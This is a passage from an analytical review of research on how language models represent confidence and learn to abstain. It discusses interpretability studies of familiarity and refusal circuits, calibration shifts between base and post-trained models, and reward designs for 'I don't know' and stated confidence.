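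Pre-training could have produced this direction, because even a model that only predicts text can use it to avoid trying to recall facts it never learned. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the last token of a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they retrieve "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

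A model can recognize a name without being confident in its answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that track confidence in chat models, using only questions that the model answered. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about undisclosed matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This hints that the feature originated in pre-training, but it was found in the chat model, and the paper doesn't compare it with the base model.

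### A default refusal and what suppresses it

A familiarity signal still has to influence whether the model answers. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, traces this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model's MLPs with transcoder features and estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

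The model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. Features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default, before processing anything about Batkin. The tokens of his name and a general feature for first names activated "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthened the "can't answer" group. Features related to sport pushed more weakly towards naming one, and the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him.

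The question and the default were the same for Michael Jordan, but his name activated features specific to him, which activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". In Gemma's circuit for injected concepts, evidence of an injection similarly suppresses a default "No".

The formula above describes this circuit reasonably well. The assistant format supplies b, s is the activity of the known-answer features, and k is the strength of the suppression. Changing s should then change the decision, and it did. When the researchers increased the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they reduced these features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

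However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the researchers believe they found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit can also explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several features active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. With the illustrative values b = 1.5 and k = 1, a signal of 2 makes A negative, so the model would usually answer even with half the signal it had for the famous name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused.

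In Karpathy's case, recognising the person suppressed the refusal, although the model didn't know the paper. The claim that Obama was born in Chicago is a similar error. Fixing such errors would take a more specific signal rather than a better threshold, because raising b enough to stop the false answer about Karpathy would also make the model decline questions it can answer about moderately famous people.

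It is harder to establish how much of this circuit comes from post-training. The same model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The refusal therefore depends on the conversation format, and models learn to refuse as an assistant in post-training. But both prompts were given to the post-trained model, so the comparison doesn't test the base model.

Anthropic has more direct evidence about harmful requests. Transcoders trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features, whereas features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, were mostly active on such text. The researchers suggest that pre-training teaches a model many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to more general features that trigger refusal. If the "can't answer" features developed the same way, the connection account would be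 right about them, and fine-tuning would also have set their high default.

### Comparing models before and after training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that the Haiku study lacks. It examines the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B alongside versions that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the developers' finished "Instruct" models.

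They first compared how the models represent facts. They ran a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement about Paris. If the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carried relevant knowledge. The important positions were nearly identical in the base and Instruct versions of each model, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from a base model into its post-trained version almost always worked. Copying them the other way often failed, which suggests that post-trained models can still use the old representations but have also developed new ones.

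Given this asymmetry, post-training could both use an existing confidence signal and create a new one. The base model's signal would probably remain readable after training, but training might add another that the base model lacks.

The researchers then tested a truthfulness direction, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. They built probes from each model's activations on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. In Llama, a probe from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own probe did. The differences in accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points.

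Steering with these directions gave the same picture. For a false statement, let P be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and let P′ be its value after steering. The effect is

(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain that the statement is true. If P rises from −0.6 to 0.84, for example, the effect is 1.44/1.6, or 0.9. On statements about cities, the Instruct model's own direction had an average effect of 0.88, counting both false statements made true and true ones made false, and the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90. Across all six sets of statements, the two never differed by more than 0.04.

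Truthfulness thus gives the clearest evidence against post-training creating the confidence signal, because the truthfulness direction from the base model works almost perfectly in the post-trained model, both for reading and for steering. However, this direction concerns statements the researchers supplied, not answers the model is about to give. It is closer to the check Gemma seems to make after answering than to a signal for declining before answering.

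The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues studied how models refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions on making explosives, which is different from admitting ignorance. They took a refusal direction from each Llama model and added it while the models processed harmless requests. The table shows how often the models then refused.

| Direction added | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
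|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | not tested | 100% | 98% |
| From the Instruct model | not tested | not tested | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. That is clearly true for the Instruct model, but adding the base direction to the SFT model worked well. Removing it made no difference, and the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. So the base direction could cause refusals in the SFT model, but the model could also refuse without it. The SFT and Instruct models also come from separate training runs on the same base model, so the columns don't show successive stages of training.

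The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 1% of harmless ones, so some link between the signal and refusal existed for harmful content before post-training, as the threshold account predicts. But changing only the threshold would have left the refusal direction as it was, and the Instruct model's direction was new. Training seems to have strengthened a weak tendency largely by building a different route to the same output. Testing whether the same is true of "I don't know" would require measuring the probability that a base model gives to an admission of ignorance after known and unknown names. This is easy to measure, but neither Ferrando's team nor Du's reports it.

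Finally, Du and colleagues compared the models' entropy neurons, the neurons in the final MLP that change a model's confidence by rescaling its logits. From the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, they selected the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. Base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain why the models' confidence differs. Their evidence makes it unlikely that training built a new set of entropy neurons. But they compared only weights, not activity, and an unchanged neuron could behave differently if its input from earlier layers changed.

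### Why chat models are less calibrated

Researchers have known for several years that confidence differs between base and post-trained models. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a base model that was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as the usual pattern, with accuracy often improving while calibration gets worse.

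Newer open models show the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These are some of its results:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
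| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

The tuned Gemma 3 27B was right 47.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.48. If almost all of this error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. The newline experiments on this same model gave the best evidence of a stored evaluation, so output probabilities can differ greatly from the information inside the network.

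The average effect is smaller in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which compared six pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The template doesn't change the weights, so some of chat models' overconfidence depends on the prompt format.

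Training can make a model overconfident without changing how its confidence ranks answers. A higher ECE after training is therefore compatible with all three accounts, and would count as evidence that training damaged the internal signal only if the ranking also got worse.

The type of training also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), however, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions made models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-4B was trained on the kinds of task it was later tested on. Training on the right answers to such tasks rewards accurate probabilities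 on them, but training on a broad collection of assistant replies does not.

Label smoothing partly corrects the overconfidence. It changes the training target to give the example token slightly less than full probability and spread the remainder over the other tokens. This reduced calibration error in all the tested models and barely affected accuracy. If such a small change can reduce the error, much of the overconfidence probably comes from how hard training pushes the outputs towards certainty rather than from lost knowledge.

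Base models are not always well calibrated either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) counted different phrasings with the same meaning as one answer. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, but they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Pre-training apparently produces useful confidence about immediate answers, but not necessarily about answers that depend on reasoning the model has yet to write.

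In models that reason, post-training can also change when confidence becomes informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared token probabilities throughout written reasoning. In a Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning, correct attempts had higher confidence than incorrect ones through most of the reasoning. In a version trained by reinforcement learning, early confidence was a poor predictor of correctness, but confidence over the whole attempt clearly separated correct attempts from incorrect ones. A change of threshold can't produce this difference. The internal signal could have changed, but the two models also write different reasoning, and that alone might change when the outcome becomes predictable.

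### Following a signal through the stages of training

Comparing checkpoints from each stage of training can show which stage caused a change, while comparing only the base and final models doesn't. Such a comparison showed that DPO made OLMo able to report injected concepts. No published study appears to have tracked a confidence signal this way.

The nearest equivalent study, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information supplied in the prompt, and whether a probe could read that information from the activations. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, when recall failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and the probe's score rose from 0.787 to 0.953. DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced the failures only to 48. The rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the model's own was 0.367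 in the base model and 0.667 in the fine-tuned one.

The base model's score of 0.787 suggests that much of the information was present before post-training, and the higher correlation afterwards fits the connection account. But the probe's score also rose, which the connection account alone doesn't predict. Fine-tuning may have made the representation clearer, or the base model may have handled the question format badly. According to the study, the comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the representation.

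By contrast, in another open model, trained on code by reinforcement learning alone, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. Output and internal information can therefore diverge during training as well as in a finished model. Researchers studying confidence who measured only refusals could mistake a change in output for a change in the confidence signal.

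More pre-training alone doesn't seem to teach a model to abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* also examined PLLuM, a group of models further pre-trained on Polish, and found no recognisable refusal in 1,600 answers. The connection account would predict this for models not taught to decline, but the threshold account could also explain it if b were low enough.

For familiarity with names, the evidence counts against Ackerman's first claim and favours his second, that training teaches later layers to turn a signal into a decision. The first claim may still be right about the evaluation that Gemma stores after its answer. Pre-training gives a model some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but less obvious reason to store an evaluation of an answer at the next newline. Google has released Gemma's base model, so researchers could repeat the newline swap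 there. If high- and low-confidence donors changed the base model's ratings as they change the post-trained model's, the stored evaluation would predate post-training. If the ratings did not change, a probe at the newline could show whether the evaluation was missing or only unused.

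## What do self-evaluation training and rewards for abstaining teach?

Ackerman's first two claims are that self-evaluation training creates representations of confidence and that reinforcement learning teaches late layers to act on them. Comparing a chat model with its base model can't isolate either effect, because developers also train chat models for many other things. Several research groups have applied these kinds of training separately, mostly to open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They aimed to reduce false answers, and few looked inside the network, but their results still narrow down what the training could be teaching.

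### Training on the model's own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a pre-trained model each question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then wrote out each question with its correct answer, followed by a query about whether the model was sure. The text ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. They trained the model on these texts with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In a variant, "I don't know" or a similar phrase replaces the answer to every question the model missed.

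In the main version, the answer in the training text is always correct, even when "I am unsure" follows it, so the model never trains on its own wrong answers. It can only learn which questions it tends to get wrong, or to detect when a correct answer is one it wouldn't have predicted.

R-Tuning had mixed results outside the subjects used in training. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. Compared with plain fine-tuning, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score on a set of factual questions from 64.1 to 77.3, but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6.

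Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained models on their own answers. They added two tokens to the vocabulary, a "confident" token that they put after each right answer and an "unconfident" token that they put after each wrong one. During fine-tuning they ignored the prediction error on the words of the wrong answers, so the model learned to follow a wrong answer with the "unconfident" token without becoming more likely to give that answer. The model's confidence is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. If the "confident" token has probability 0.6 and the "unconfident" token 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

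This confidence predicted errors better than token probabilities or verbal confidence did. It also helped on multiple-choice questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option, although the training included no such questions. Since the new token comes after the answer, the network can evaluate the answer first, as Gemma seems to do at the newline.

Other researchers have trained models to rate their own confidence with a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence from a question and an answer, using the model's measured accuracy as the target.

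The training labels can come from the model's own behaviour instead of from correct answers. In a second version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This generally worked better than labels based on correct answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) likewise trains abstention on a model's own signs of doubt and finds them competitive with a labelled dataset. Such labels add no information about truth beyond what the model's behaviour already contains, so their success fits the connection account, in which training teaches a model to express uncertainty it already has.

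### What different rewards encourage

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering has an expected reward of p and declining has an expected reward of 0. The model should therefore answer however small p is.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ and declining still earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

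which is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3 the threshold is 75%. At λ = 1, a question with p = 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model should answer. A question with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it should decline.

Designers can also keep the scores for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and change the reward for declining. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user picks a risk score t between 0 and 1, and declining earns 2t − 1. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above t.

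Damani and colleagues reward confidence instead of abstention. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form is largest when q = p, so the model gets its highest expected reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right.

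| Stated confidence | Expected reward at p = 0.9 | Expected reward at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

The rows for 0 and 1 match the rewards for declining and answering at λ = 1. Rewarding abstention is therefore a coarser version of rewarding confidence, in which the model can choose only 0 or 1.

Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, plus log(q) if the answer is right or log(1 − q) if it is wrong. With p = 0.5, the best possible expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but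 avoids this problem by having the model answer first and then training only its confidence.

### Any predictor of error earns the reward

These formulas don't depend on how the model estimates p. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. If it can't tell the two halves apart, its best policy under Damani and colleagues' reward is to state 0.6 every time, which earns 0.36 on average. If it can, it does best by stating 0.9 on one half and 0.3 on the other, which earns 0.81 and 0.09, or 0.45 on average. Telling the halves apart also raises the average abstention reward with λ = 1, from 0.2 for answering everything to 0.4 for answering only the easier half.

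The model gains equally whether it separates the two halves by a retrieval signal in its middle layers or by the word "award" in the question. Suppose a cue in the wording sorts five sixths of the questions correctly, so that the model's accuracy is 0.8 on those that look easy and 0.4 on those that look hard. Stating those numbers earns 0.40, and an internal signal that sorted every question correctly would add only 0.05. Training therefore favours an internal signal only to the extent that it predicts errors the wording doesn't.

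That extra information may be small on familiar material, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text-only classifier beat their probes on trivia in most models. A reward for abstaining could produce Ackerman's mechanism, but a model could get nearly as much reward by learning which topics to avoid. The difference should show on subjects that the training didn't cover, where cues specific to the training questions no longer help.

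### Rewards for "I don't know"

*TruthRL*, which Meta researchers co-wrote, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For each question, the training algorithm samples a group of responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If some responses decline and the rest are wrong, declining gets an above-average reward and becomes more common. If wrong answers and refusals both get −1, training doesn't favor declining over answering wrongly.

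A refusal scores zero, so it falls below the group's average only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The paper describes declining as penalised in any group that contains a right answer, but in a group with one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the refusal still does better than average. Declining is therefore penalised only when more than half of the attempted answers are right, which is the same 50% threshold as before, estimated separately for each question.

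The table shows how Llama did on four question sets, including CRAG, without retrieved documents. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
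| Reinforcement learning, no credit for declining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Models trained with TruthRL and R-Tuning declined to answer about equally often, but the TruthRL model kept nearly all of the original model's right answers, while the R-Tuning model lost more than a third of them. This version of R-Tuning teaches the model to say "I don't know" to every question it never answered correctly in 256 attempts. When the R-Tuning model did answer, it was right about as often as the original model. It was still selective in one sense, because it did better than a model fine-tuned on correct answers alone, which was much less accurate than the original.

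The researchers also varied the reward for declining. These results are for Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents. The threshold column is calculated from the formula above.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 should make the model decline questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. It declined 9.7 percentage points more questions, and its right answers fell by 6.1 points. About 63% of the extra refusals therefore replaced right answers, which is within the expected range. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the extra refusals replaced right answers, although the formula gives 25% to 50%. These comparisons are rough because each row comes from a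 separately trained model whose answers may differ in other ways. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the reward for declining controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

TruthRL concludes that the model has learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The model declined to answer 84.5% of the hard questions that almost no method could answer. But it could instead have learned which kinds of question are hard, and the study doesn't include a text-only comparison or examine the model's activations.

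Two training methods transferred very differently to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model declined 91% of them, though the original model solved 83%. It may have been refusing indiscriminately, but it may also have lost the ability to solve most of the problems, since fine-tuning on correct answers alone cut accuracy to 16%. The TruthRL model solved 85% and declined 3%. This suggests that TruthRL avoided these side effects, but the model declined too rarely to give much evidence about whether its judgment of its own knowledge carries over to maths.

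Some models can respond to a penalty for wrong answers without new training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the score for each outcome, asked them to state their confidence and gave them some principles about honesty. Right answers earned 1, wrong ones −1 and refusals 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 70%. With these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about obscure facts, compared with 97% without them. The researchers then made it guess the answers it had withheld, and found that it had declined 64% of all the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right.

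GPT-5 mini must already have had some way to link signs of error to a refusal, perhaps from earlier post-training. Llama 3 8B was much less selective. With just an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

TruthRL gives some support to Ackerman's guess about reinforcement learning, because it shows that researchers at Meta have tested a reward for declining to answer and that the reward works on small models. It doesn't show that Meta trains its released models this way.

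### Rewards for stated confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. The model answered each question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and only the rating affected what it learned. The table compares the result with other ways of measuring the same model's confidence.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
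| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated, after training | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The model's accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, its token probabilities and hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information but couldn't use it well, and that training let the model express it. This is plausible, but the final score of 0.86 alone doesn't establish it. The text-only classifier in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study scored up to 0.85 on the same trivia dataset, so a model could get close to 0.86 by learning which questions are hard.

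The results on subjects other than trivia are more informative. On medical exam questions, training raised the model's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 and lowered its ECE from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE did not improve. The probe's AUROC was only 0.55 on the medical questions and 0.54 on the common-sense ones. So some of what the model learned from trivia helped with medicine, though much less than with trivia, and it was more general than what the probe learned.

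Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. With each question, they gave the model eight paragraphs that included both, one or neither of the two it needed. The model reasoned in writing, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The researchers tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

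| Source of the confidence | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's statement | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Statement after training for accuracy only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer's probability after training for accuracy only | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
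| Statement after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as training on accuracy alone, scoring 62.1% on the similar questions compared with 63.0%. Its calibration on those questions was excellent, but the prompt contains an obvious cue, because a careful reader can see whether the necessary paragraphs are missing. The probability of the answer also ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. On the similar questions, then, training may have mainly taught the model to state well-calibrated confidence using information that was already available.

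On the six other sets, which don't offer missing paragraphs as a cue, RLCR ranked answers better than any alternative. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the internal representations that produced the answer. Only the last resembles Ackerman's mechanism.

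The researchers tested the first reason by telling the model to skip the written analysis. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on the similar questions and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the others, but both were still much lower than after training for accuracy alone. The written analysis therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

The separate classifier is relevant to the third reason. It started from the same base model and learned to predict whether an answer was right from the question and the written solution, without access to the activations that produced the solution. This makes it similar to the outsider in Song and colleagues' test of introspection. RLCR did slightly better than the classifier on the similar questions (0.69 versus 0.66) and better by a larger margin on the other sets (0.68 versus 0.58), as we would expect if RLCR used internal information.

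But the comparison wasn't like for like, because the classifier judged answers from a different model, the one trained only for accuracy, and couldn't write out an analysis first. In a second experiment, with maths problems, the classifier did better than RLCR on problems like those in training, scoring 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67. RLCR still did better on other subjects, but its advantage shrank to 0.60 versus 0.55. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR raised its scores to 0.78 on problems like those in training and 0.66 on other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

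Transfer between tasks can also show what a model has learned. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model to rate single answers, then tested it on rating every item in a list of answers. Its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model and 0.73 for one trained on lists. These two tasks are very similar. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two that differ more. One version of a model learns to rate its confidence in one answer numerically, another learns to compare its confidence across two questions, and a third learns both. A model that had learned to read a general confidence signal should be able to use it for either task, but one that had only learned which number to attach to which kind of question would struggle with the comparison.

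### Why confidence can stay stuck on a few numbers

A reward that favours accurate confidence doesn't guarantee that a model learns to state it. Suppose the model chooses between several confidence values, and value i has probability πᵢ and expected reward rᵢ. The basic update to the logit of that value is proportional to

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all the values. Take a question with p = 0.3. Stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average and stating 1 earns −0.4. If the model states 0.3 only 2% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, the update in favour of 0.3 is about 0.01. If it states each value half of the time, the update is 0.12, or about 13 times larger. The value that most needs to become more common is the one that learns most slowly.

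*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a reason why stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values throughout training. It proposes a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to spread out the values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds the same concentration even after RLCR, with right and wrong answers sharing the same few confidence values. It proposes computing confidence so that the calibration error can adjust the network directly, rather than through a sampled number and a reward.

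Abstention has the same problem in a more extreme form. If a model never says "I don't know" in its sampled responses, the reward for declining has nothing to reinforce. So a model that still seems overconfident after this kind of training may have a good internal signal but have had too few chances to learn to connect it to the right words.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, so the first formula predicts that the models will learn to guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others leave out information. In one, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. The researchers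 also made new questions from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure was recall, the share of questions without a definite answer on which the model abstained.

In a comparison of two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The reasoning models often made up missing information, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. Giving them more tokens to reason with raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

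Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of post-training. Post-training as a whole improved recall, except on questions with missing context, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, lowered it. This is what the formula predicts, because a model never earns a reward by declining when every training question has an answer.

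These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the drop isn't inevitable. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, declined about half of the questions on SimpleQA. The two tests measure different abilities, though. A signal of failed recall would help with SimpleQA questions, which have answers that the model may not know, but it wouldn't reveal that a dog's weight is missing from the question.

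*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution, but often fail to abstain. If that is right, reasoning training may leave the internal signal (s in the earlier formula) unchanged and either weaken its link to abstention (a lower k) or just raise the threshold for abstaining (a lower b).

### Activations before and after confidence training

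Few studies compare a model's activations before and after training for confidence or abstention. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did so in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, after training a model on factual questions with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is RLCR's reward in a different form. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

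Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the token where the model states its confidence. Before training, the final layers favoured high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, these layers shifted the stated confidence towards low numbers for many of the wrong answers. The researchers also compared the overall activations before and after training using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only in rotation and overall size. By this measure, training changed the network's representations little. They conclude that the confidence signal existed before training, and that training made late layers better at expressing it.

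This is what Ackerman's second claim predicts, and it counts against his first. But the evidence that the signal existed before training is indirect. In the untrained model, the logit lens showed high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong, which we would also see if there were no signal. CKA compares the overall arrangement of activations, so it would barely change if training added one new direction among thousands. Better evidence would come from steering the trained model along a correctness direction taken from the untrained one, as Du and colleagues did with truthfulness.

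The same researchers also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below about 57%. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because only 59% of responses included the required answer line before training and nearly all did afterwards.

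This training changed the network more than the confidence training did, and it changed activations most in the late layers. A probe near the first marker could predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and it worked best in the middle layers. This resembles the arrangement Ackerman proposed, with a signal in the middle of the network and a learned response near the end. However, late layers affect the next token most directly, so any training that makes a marker more common would probably change them most, whether the trigger was an internal sign of error or a familiar kind of hard question.

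## Can late layers predict the answer the model itself would give?

Turning low confidence into "I don't know" takes little computation, but predicting a fact about the answer takes more, because the network has to work out the answer before it can work out the fact. Ackerman's third claim concerns this harder task. He suggests that post-training may settle the answer in earlier layers and free the final ones for other work, which is the most speculative part of his proposal.

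*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the layer would matter. A model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" has to give the second character of that continuation, "u", without writing "Fuji" first. If it does this in two steps, one layer has to represent "Fuji" and a later layer has to turn "Fuji" into "u". As with a confidence signal, the earlier the layer in which "Fuji" appears, the more layers remain for the second step, even if that step happens at a later token.

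The conjecture makes three predictions:

- "Fuji" should be decodable at an earlier layer after post-training than before it.
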